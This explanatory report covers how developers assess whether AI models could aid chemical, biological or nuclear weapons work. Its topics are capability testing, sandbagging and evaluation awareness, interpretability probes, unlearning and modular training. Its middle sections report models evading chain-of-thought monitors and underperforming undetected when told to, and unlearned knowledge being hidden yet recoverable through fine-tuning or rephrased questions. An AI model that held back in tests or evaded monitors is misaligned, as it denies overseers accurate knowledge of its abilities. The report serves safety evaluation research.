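A developer can also test the finished model instead of examining its training data. If skilled testers try hard to get dangerous help from the model and fail, the developer can argue that other people would fail too. Anthropic and OpenAI relied on this argument until 2025, when both stopped using it to claim that their most capable models could not help novices. They still make the narrower claim that these models cannot replace a leading expert.

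### The steps and their assumptions

A safety case is a developer's argument that a model is safe enough. It can rest on the claim that the model is too weak to help anyone cause a given harm, even someone who gets past its refusals and filters. The developer first decides which potential misusers to consider, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, and works out which tasks they would have to complete. Testers then try to get the model to do those tasks, using as much skill, time and equipment as a realistic adversary could have. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that an adversary couldn't get it to do the tasks either.

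This assumes that the project needs those tasks. One essential task that neither the person nor the model can do is enough to stop a project, which makes the developer's job easier. But the person may know someone who can do it, or the testers may have overlooked a simpler route.

Testers can rarely give a model the real tasks, which would be dangerous or illegal, so they use safer substitutes and assume that failure on these predicts failure on the real ones. The scoring can also be wrong. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report Anthropic published with that model, describes a test whose automated scoring may reject workable designs and pass unworkable ones. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

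A model that refuses to answer can look like one that doesn't know the answer. Developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version, from which they have removed the training to refuse. Anthropic's testers generally used such a version of Mythos 5.1, with web search and research tools, but it still occasionally refused or did poorly on sensitive biology tasks. Outside testers also have little time, while someone who has stolen a model's weights has no deadline. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio delivered its final report on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after first getting access to the model, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

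Finally, testers have to decide what counts as failure. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced a dangerous input with a harmless one and then went on helping. The model had not done what the tester asked, but SecureBio warned that a user might be able to apply the same help to the dangerous input.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose that testers run 300 independent trials and the model never gives harmful help. If its true success rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^300. This comes to 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a success, the upper limit is

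p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large.

| Trials without a success | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A limit of 1% may not be low enough. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They would still have to recognise a good answer among the many bad ones, which is hard for a novice and easier for an expert.

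The calculation also requires independent trials. Testers who try ten tasks 30 times each have run 300 trials, but if the model nearly always fails a task that it failed the first time, the repeats add little information. With no successes on ten tasks, the limit is 26%, compared with 1% for 300 independent trials. Grading errors matter less. If graders notice only 80% of the successes, the 1% limit rises to about 1.2%.

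A larger problem is that the limit applies only to the kind of trial the testers ran. Three hundred failures without a search tool don't show that a user with one would rarely succeed, and neither would more trials of the same kind. The same is true if real users are more skilled than the testers or have retrained the model.

### Why Anthropic could no longer rule out the risk

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of the numbered levels to which it ties its precautions. These protections include conversation classifiers that block only a narrow class of dangerous content. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop CBRN weapons.

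Tests of knowledge became less reassuring. Within a year, Claude models went from scoring below leading experts to comfortably above them on a test of practical virology problems, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

Anthropic also ran trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense specialists graded the plans. Participants who used Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. A similar experiment in 2023, using earlier models, found no statistically significant difference.

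Having a good written plan isn't enough to make a weapon. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial using basic, harmless procedures and found no sign that Claude helped. But only eight people took part, and even those without Claude did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many people thought, though eight people doing simple tasks can't establish that either.

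The evidence on Opus 4 was therefore mixed, and it did not show that the model could help someone build a weapon. Mixed evidence is still enough to defeat an inability argument, because the developer has to show that the model can't help. OpenAI was in a similar position in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on the web. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company still chose to treat the system as "High capability", a level it defines by that kind of help.

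Soon the argument could no longer be made for smaller models either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) assigns the same level to all three models released that July, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

### What the latest system cards claim

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the novice threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the expert threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure about the novice threshold, but it treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it and relies on classifiers, access controls and protection of the weights to keep the risk low. The expert threshold is the only one that Anthropic claims the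 model has not crossed.

For that claim, Anthropic asked experts to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight that few specialists could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third found it very weak and gave it 0. No expert has yet given a Claude model a 4, but the chemists' disagreement suggests that the result depends heavily on which experts the developer asks.

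Anthropic bases its judgement on the model's weaknesses, which include few original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to notice. These mistakes give limited protection. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while other users carried them forward. The expert threshold concerns well-funded teams, which are more likely than novices to include people who can catch the model's errors.

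Anthropic also tested the model on a harmless task, defending a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Five PhD-level biologists each worked with a specialist in language models for 16 hours. The teams with a plant-disease expert did only slightly better than those with a general microbiologist, and the graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Five teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests the model can make up for much of a missing specialist's knowledge.

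The newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same system with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the results of another exercise from the models' system card. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so some of the weakness may not have come from the model itself.

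Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the expert threshold, but wanted to know what score would have led Anthropic to conclude that it had. Mowshowitz also doubted that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, notes that Anthropic appears to have introduced no new automated test for the expert threshold since May 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated definition of the threshold among the company's recent policy changes.

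OpenAI makes a similar claim about GPT-6.2 Astra. It rates the model High in biology and chemistry but not Critical, the next level up, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes separate tests for the two levels. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the verdict of two leading experts in pandemic science, who tried a version without safeguards and found it weak at thinking of new biological threats. OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, like an adversary without specialist knowledge, so their verdict is weak evidence about what an expert could get from the model. In another test, the model had to carry out weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

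SecureBio's independent tests make it hard to claim that GPT-6.2 Astra lacks the relevant knowledge. The model scored about 61% on the same virology test that Anthropic uses, while experts scored 21.6%. It did worse than its predecessor on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no clear jump in overall ability.

Google also combines capability tests with safeguards. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), describes an assessment against set levels of CBRN capability, safeguards that operate while people use the model, monitoring after launch and a trusted-access programme.

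For a smaller model, a developer can argue that it is no more dangerous than a larger one that is already available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a model that does not advance the company's capability frontier, and Anthropic may skip trials with people for such models. But if the larger model has already crossed the novice threshold, the smaller one could be weaker and still cross it.

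### Retraining a model to find its limits

Testing a helpful-only version is not enough for an open-weight model, because anyone can train it further. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company estimated how dangerous someone could make it. They retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They then ran OpenAI's tests for severe risks on the retrained versions and compared the results with those of other models.

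The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, an OpenAI model with private weights that the company had rated below High in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, the retrained model may have been slightly more capable in biology but did not advance the field substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss's weights.

This test is more demanding than counting refusals, because the developer plays the adversary with better equipment and more expertise than most adversaries have. But it shows only that one team using 2025 methods did not get further, and later methods may work better.

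Both comparisons also depend on the models available at the time. If other open-weight models are already almost as capable, a new release adds little risk, but a series of such releases could together add a lot. The comparison with o3 avoids this problem because o3 had a rating of its own. However, that rating relied on tests with the same weaknesses as those used in any other inability argument.

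In 2026, SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one without biological safeguards. Removing safeguards shows what a model will do without them, but retraining can also add ability. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the version without safeguards is a reasonable worst case as long as nobody steals the weights. If someone steals them, the developer needs an estimate that accounts for retraining, like the one for gpt-oss.

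### Models that hold back or recognise a test

An argument that a model is unable to help assumes that the model tried its best in testing. If the model deliberately did worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging, the argument is worthless. Sandbagging doesn't affect evidence that a model is capable, because a model can't fake a correct answer to a hard question. It would therefore not undermine Anthropic's decision on Opus 4, but it could undermine the claim that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the expert threshold.

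Current models can underperform without being caught, at least when someone asks them to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model was able to remain undetected when told to do badly in tests and avoid the monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This does not show that the model underperforms unprompted. In its tests of ordinary behaviour, OpenAI found the model less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security rules.

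A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The trials in the earlier calculation would then differ from real use, and repeating them would not correct the difference. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the system card that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

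OpenAI counted the cases in which GPT-6 Astra reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored, but only using what the model wrote in its chain of thought. The count would miss any case in which the model recognised a test without writing that it had. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra already did this, and expects future versions to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. A few days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

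GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than its predecessor on some of the biology tests for the High level, and Mowshowitz wondered whether it was holding back. Such small drops also occur for ordinary reasons, such as chance or a change in training, and the scores alone don't show the cause.

Refusals cause a similar problem without any intent to deceive. SecureBio removes refused questions before calculating a model's score, so that refusals don't count as ignorance. But if a model refuses mostly the most dangerous questions, the score mainly measures how well it answers the less dangerous ones.

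Some evidence suggests that the reported weaknesses are real. Mythos 5.2 also overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered in the exercises with harmless tasks, where a model would have less reason to hide its ability. Experts found similar problems in Mythos 5.1 on weapons-related work, and OpenAI's experts found a lack of original ideas in GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that held back only on dangerous subjects would be expected to do better on the harmless tasks, but these results don't rule out a model that holds back whenever it recognises a test, since it would do badly on both.

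Another check is to retrain the model on correct answers, which pushes it to show what it knows. This is most practical when testers have those answers, as they do for questions about known science. Nobody has the correct answers for inventing a new weapon, which is the ability the expert threshold is meant to capture. Anthropic's August risk report lists two limitations of its assessment of misaligned models: they may be better at covert action than the company believes, and they may recognize evaluations more often.

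## Can looking inside a model prove that knowledge is absent?

Tests of a model's answers miss knowledge that the model has learned but doesn't show. Someone with access to the model's weights can also study how it computes its answers, which is known as interpretability. Such work could support three claims about dangerous knowledge.

The weakest claim is that an inspector searched the model and found no trace of the knowledge. A stronger claim is that the developer confined the knowledge to one part of the model during training and then removed that part. The strongest would be a mathematical proof of a limit on what the model can output in response to any prompt.

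Searches have found a good deal of knowledge that developers had tried to remove, but a search can't show that nothing is left. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, confinement has worked about as well as data filtering. The best-known attempt to derive proofs from a model's inner workings covered toy models that compare a few numbers.

### Why finding nothing proves little

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these to the next layer. Activations change with the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one prompt to another. Most inspection tools read activations.

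The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that someone trains to read one kind of information from the activations. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model can tell true statements about a subject from false ones. They run the model on several hundred statements already labelled true or false and record the activations h for each. They then look for the numbers w and b that bring

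p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

as close as possible to 1 for the true statements and to 0 for the false ones. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information about which ones are true.

A successful probe may have picked up a quirk of the wording, or learned the subject from the labels instead of reading it from the model. To check, the inspector can train the same kind of probe on a model that never learned the subject. If that probe does worse, the first result is good evidence that the knowledge is present. Gekhman and colleagues used a classifier of this kind to find correct answers that a model never gave in 1,000 attempts.

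A failed probe is much harder to interpret. The inspector may have read the wrong layer, or the model may store the information in a form that such a simple classifier can't read. A model answering a question about tax law is also unlikely to activate what it learned about virology, so the inspector has to find a prompt that activates the relevant knowledge. The inspector must also already know the hazardous facts to label the statements.

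Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence is. Say that an inspector thinks a model is as likely as not to hold some piece of knowledge, and uses a tool that finds such knowledge 75% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the tool finds the knowledge, the question is settled. If it finds nothing, the probability that the model holds the knowledge is still

(0.5 × 0.25) ÷ (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5) = 20%.

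Running the same tool again may not help, since it will probably miss the same things. To do this calculation, the inspector also needs to know how often the tool misses knowledge that is present, which requires testing it on models known to have that knowledge.

### Tools that turn activity into text

A probe detects only what its designer chose to look for, but other tools translate a model's activity into words without a predefined list of targets. One is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026. It estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the words the model later produces, and averages this over many positions in a large amount of text. It then uses this average to convert the activations at that layer into a ranked list of words. If someone asks for the capital of the country where a famous tower stands, the lens might show the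 country's name in the middle layers, even though the model writes only the name of the city.

The average is noisy, and some of the words in the list are spurious. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards the noisiest groups of activations and filters out some of the spurious words. It detected the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present this as preliminary work.

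Researchers can also apply the lens to single neurons, the units inside each layer that respond to particular patterns. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's running computation. Because the weights determine that list, an inspector can read what a neuron contributes without finding a prompt that activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) read neurons this way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, they found a neuron that pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

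An inspector who found this neuron would learn that the model uses the word "John", but not whether it knows who wrote the Gospel. Facts depend on combinations of neurons. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on this research, making the model lose a fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons usually represent concepts related to the fact, so someone who already knows where to look can read it. But reading the neurons one by one would not produce a list of everything the model knows.

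The same experiments show why a wrong answer is ambiguous. When the researchers interfered with the neurons that helped the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges, another Latin American author. It had lost the name but kept enough related knowledge to make a plausible guess.

### What unlearning leaves behind

Models that have gone through unlearning are a useful test for these tools, because they certainly had the knowledge at one time. The developer starts with a finished model and two sets of text, one to forget and one to retain, and trains the model further to reduce

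total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the first set or refuses to discuss it, and the retain loss is low when the model works normally on the second. The number λ sets the balance between them. Training can reduce the total without removing the knowledge, for example by changing the weights in a way that only stops the model from expressing what it knows.

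*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) sorts the main unlearning methods into three families. The first trains the model to say that it doesn't know. The second scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted subject, and includes the method that Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark. The third makes the model less likely to produce the original text.

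In published studies, further training easily reverses unlearning. After Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained a model on some of the facts it had unlearned, its accuracy on other unlearned facts returned to 88% of the original level. Nobody could have inferred those other facts from the ones used in retraining, so the model must still have contained them.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined public models that other researchers had made to unlearn cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some of the models scored close to chance when they had to pick a letter from A to D. But ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that when Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities of the full answers instead, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first for most of the questions they had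 answered correctly before unlearning.

The neurons helped to explain the difference. Some methods had taught the model to disrupt its own computation whenever the text was about cybersecurity. Others let the model work out the answer, then suppressed it in the last few layers. *Erase or Hide?* similarly finds that widely used methods create neurons that hide the target knowledge instead of erasing it. The other nine models in the cybersecurity study may have lost the knowledge or hidden it from this test as well.

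Changing the questions can also reveal knowledge that a model was supposed to have forgotten. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten specific information. When the researchers varied the questions and prompted more strategically, they recovered some of those facts. The highest recovery rate was 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

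Gu and colleagues tested whether an unlearned model is honest about what it doesn't know. It should say that it doesn't know, say so again when asked again, and still answer questions about everything else. None of the nine methods they tested met this standard. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, a model with scrambled activity made up a description of the drug. A model from the third family kept repeating the same odd tokens.

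Models trained to say "I don't know" were the most misleading. They refused often, but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the subject they were supposed to have forgotten. Gu and colleagues therefore measured how many refusals survived a simple follow-up question:

refusal after two rounds = share refused at first × share of those refused again.

A model that refuses 60% of questions, and refuses half of those again on the follow-up, scores 30%. In the multiple-choice tests, the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option. As a control, they replaced it with "I like the weather in California" in the same position. Some models had been choosing the fifth option because of its position, and the rate at which they chose "I don't know" fell towards chance once the researchers shuffled the options.

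Their own method, ReVa, trains a model with scrambled activity to process forgotten subjects more like questions it refuses. After two rounds, it scored nearly twice as high as the next best method. This helps users, who would rather hear "I don't know" than an invented answer, but it makes little difference to an inspector, because a model whose knowledge is only hidden could refuse just as consistently.

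### Confining knowledge to a removable part

During training, a developer can control where the model stores hazardous knowledge instead of searching for it afterwards. In a method called gradient routing, text labelled as hazardous mainly adjusts a chosen group of parameters, which the developer can later delete.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested one form of this, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They reserved some of a model's parameters for the unwanted subject and let text labelled as covering that subject adjust only those parameters. In one experiment, they removed biology knowledge from a small model trained on English Wikipedia. Undoing this removal took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as undoing removal by the scrambling method from the WMDP paper. Selective masking also worked better than data filtering when some text was wrongly labelled.

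Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, called GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject to every layer of the model, next to a large core that is always on. A layer's output is the sum of the parts that are switched on:

output = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h).

Here h is the input to the layer, E₁ is the core and the other Es are the modules. Each m is 1 if the corresponding part is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1.

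Training depends on the label of each batch. Ordinary text trains the core, sometimes with one random module switched on so that the core learns to work with or without it. For virology text, the core and the virology module are both switched on. Each batch of this text updates the module, but updates the core only with a probability that the developer sets. After training, the developer can switch off the virology module for most users, or delete it before publishing the weights.

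In the main experiment with dual-use subjects, that probability was 0.5, so about half of the virology batches also adjusted the parameters that every user's version contains. Selective masking aims at a stricter separation for labelled text, but Roland and colleagues allowed some mixing because it helps the model learn the subject. A developer therefore can't claim from the design alone that the knowledge ended up in the module, and Roland and colleagues had to measure whether it did.

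#### The compute ratio

They measured it by comparing each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the text. For a given subject, let L(s) be the baseline's prediction error after s steps of training, and let L⁻¹ run the curve backwards, from an error to the step at which the baseline reached it. Then

compute ratio = L⁻¹(error of the tested model) ÷ L⁻¹(final error of the baseline).

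Say the baseline trained for 100,000 steps. If a model with its virology module switched off predicts virology text as well as the baseline did after 40,000 steps, the ratio is 0.4. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 for everything the developer wants to keep and 0 for everything removed.

In practice the ratio doesn't get near 0. Roland and colleagues first tried GRAM on two million simple children's stories sorted by topic. A model trained without any stories from the topic "A Deadline or Time Limit" still had a ratio of 0.65 on those stories, because most of what helps a model predict one children's story also helps it predict another. The ratio is useful for comparing GRAM with filtering, but not for identifying which facts a model has kept.

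The table compares the two methods on the stories and on a later test in which half of the training data had no labels.

| Compute ratio | GRAM | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ordinary topics | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Stories, restricted topics kept | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Stories, one restricted topic removed | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Dual-use subjects removed, half the labels missing | 0.60 | 0.85 |

#### Virology and nuclear physics

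The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters. The ordinary text was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, scientific papers and computer code. The four restricted subjects, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The nuclear physics text came from scientific papers and the US Department of Energy's research repository, so the result applies to published physics, not weapons design.

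GRAM and filtering had roughly the same performance on ordinary text, on the subjects they kept and on those they removed. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM needed one. GRAM's modules also worked together, so four modules give 16 possible combinations. An unlearning method in the same experiment initially lowered performance on the removed subjects, but fine-tuning mostly restored it.

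A simpler approach did about as well as GRAM when all the labels were right. It trains the core only on text not labelled as restricted, which is easier to explain to an auditor. It then freezes the core and trains a small add-on for each restricted subject. But the add-ons generally interfered with one another when the researchers switched on several at once, and the method was no better than filtering when labels were missing.

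GRAM's advantage when labels are missing is its most interesting result for hazardous knowledge, since every filter misses some documents. Filtering treats an unlabelled virology paper as ordinary text, so the shared parameters learn from it. GRAM switches on all the modules for unlabelled text and updates all the parameters on it. Roland and colleagues think the virology module, having already specialised on labelled papers, absorbs most of the knowledge in the unlabelled ones, but they have not confirmed this. The experiment removed labels from half the data, whereas the documents a real filter misses may be the ones that look least like others on the subject.

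#### Larger models and a limited adversary

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell for both GRAM and filtering, while performance on ordinary text held steady. They suggest that a small baseline mostly learns general features of language, which any text can teach, while a large one learns more of the subject itself. Like the slowdown that Rathi and Radford measured, this is a gap relative to a stronger baseline, not a fall in what the model knows. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. At 5 billion, GRAM's result on the virology it was supposed to keep did not fit the trend, which they attribute to its settings.

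To test whether removed knowledge would return, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each removed subject, about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did and much better than unlearning. But half a million tokens is around 50 research papers, and O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text in their largest attack on filtered models. Roland and colleagues also used the same amount for every model size, so the larger models faced a weaker attack in proportion to their training. They say the test represents a limited adversary, and they expect partial recovery with more data or computing, even from filtered models. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method, DETER, failed after about 2 million tokens of medical text, so a test with half a million would not have found its limit either.

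All of these results measure how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues did not establish how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. That training could strengthen or weaken the separation. They also accept that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous ability from a useful one that depends on the same knowledge.

Someone with only the published weights could not tell that a module had been removed, or what knowledge was removed with it. To check a claim that the dangerous knowledge was confined to that module, an auditor would need records of how the developer labelled and routed the data, as well as a retraining test on the finished model. A developer who keeps the removed modules would have to secure them, because reconnecting one restores the ability.

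### Proofs that cover every output

A test samples some prompts, while a proof could cover all of them, including those that no tester thought of. The developer would define a set H of forbidden outputs and prove that, for every prompt x,

P(output is in H, given x) ≤ ε,

where ε is some very small number.

In 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a research programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It requires a mathematical model of the world in which the AI system acts, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification. The programme was a plan for AI systems in general and did not include such a proof for a large language model.

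Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried a small version the same year, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained tiny single-layer models to pick the largest number from a short list, then proved how often the models would be right. One way to prove this is to run the model on every possible list. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million, which a computer can easily check. A shorter proof has to cover many lists at once, which requires some understanding of how the model works. They compared 102 proof strategies and found that a more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. But where they could explain part of a model only approximately, the errors built up through the calculation and weakened the guarantees.

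Checking every possible prompt is impossible for a chatbot. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different prompts that are just 20 tokens long. Engineers have proved properties of larger networks, including image classifiers with millions of parameters, but these proofs usually show only that small changes to a particular picture won't change its label. A proof that a model lacks weapons knowledge would need to cover every way of asking for it.

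The theorem would also need a definition of H. Glukhov and colleagues' argument about coded answers applies here too, because a forbidden answer in code can look like any harmless message. Whether an output belongs in H then depends on what the user can decode, which is not a property of the model. The definition would also have to settle whether H includes a summary of hazardous text that the user pasted into the prompt. Better proof-finding software would not settle these questions, because people have to decide what the theorem should state before anyone can prove it.

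### How well researchers understand current models

Searches and compact proofs both depend on how much of a model researchers can explain, and in the autumn of 2026 researchers disagreed sharply about how much that was. For several years, most had thought that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, which would have to be separated before anyone could interpret the network. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was largely mistaken. Cammarata looked separately at what each neuron does when its activation is positive and when it is negative. In a preliminary audit of one open model, roughly 90% of these cases had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

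*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with measurements on another model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons were also enough to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages a neuron would respond to from random text. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons mix unrelated meanings.

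Other researchers were not persuaded. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed the claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata and Hilton may both be roughly right, because researchers can describe most of a model's parts without understanding what those parts do together.

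Even if Cammarata's estimate is correct, the unexplained part of a model could still hold a lot of hidden knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 460,000 neurons, each with two directions, which makes 920,000 directions. If 2 to 4% of those were unexplained, as in the model Cammarata audited, there would be between 18,000 and 37,000 unexplained directions, and a single fact can depend on fewer than 300 neurons. A rare technical fact also affects so little text that a model could lose it completely with no visible change in its average prediction error, so the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues could mostly ignore may still matter for that fact.

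Larger models also give an inspector more to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within each family of conventional models, the larger ones needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

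The most direct evidence on how much an inspector would miss comes from an auditing exercise in the research by Shone and Dunlap. It used 68 small modifications to models, 58 of which had introduced a hidden behaviour. One kind of modified model gave hints about a secret word but would never say it or confirm a correct guess. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, did not know what each model had been trained to do. According to 凤凰网, it identified the behaviour correctly in 40% of its attempts when it could only read the model's outputs, and in 75% when it could also use readings from the neurons and from the changes made by fine-tuning. Even with that access, it failed a quarter of the time on models that did have a hidden behaviour. Finding a fact learned in pretraining could be harder, since there may be no earlier version of the model to compare it with.

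Two of the leading research groups have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. It now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

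Observing a model from the outside is becoming less informative. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of what it does. Tools that turn internal activity into words are making good progress, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in its products, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Monitoring is also easier than certifying ignorance. A monitor is useful if it catches some of the problems that arise while a model is running, whereas an inspector would have to rule out knowledge that the model may never have used.

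## What is different about classified nuclear information?

Every method described so far requires someone to know which facts a model should lack. A developer can hire scientists with that knowledge for biological and chemical weapons, but US law restricts much of the knowledge about nuclear weapons to people with security clearances, which most people who build AI models don't have.

### Restricted Data and "born secret"

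Congress created the legal category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it, slightly reworded, in the 1954 Act that replaced it. The definition, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page repeats, covers all information about three subjects:

- how to design, make or use atomic weapons
- how to produce special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
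- how to get energy from that material

Restricted Data excludes anything the government has declassified or moved to another category. Without that exception, an ordinary textbook on nuclear power would be Restricted Data, because the third subject in the definition covers civilian reactors. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, explains that the 1954 Act made it easier to release information, partly so that private companies could build reactors. The Act let officials declassify anything that posed no "undue risk", whereas the 1946 test had allowed them to declassify only what would not harm national security at all. The boundary of the category therefore depends on decades of separate decisions, and a developer can't work it out from the statute.

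Most US government secrets become secret when an official decides to classify them, but information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is classified from the moment someone produces it. Officials can only remove it from the category. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret" or "born classified". It applies to private work as well as government work, and Quist points out that someone without a clearance could therefore create Restricted Data and have no right to possess it. The Act forbids passing the information to people who are not authorised to have it, but it does not forbid generating it.

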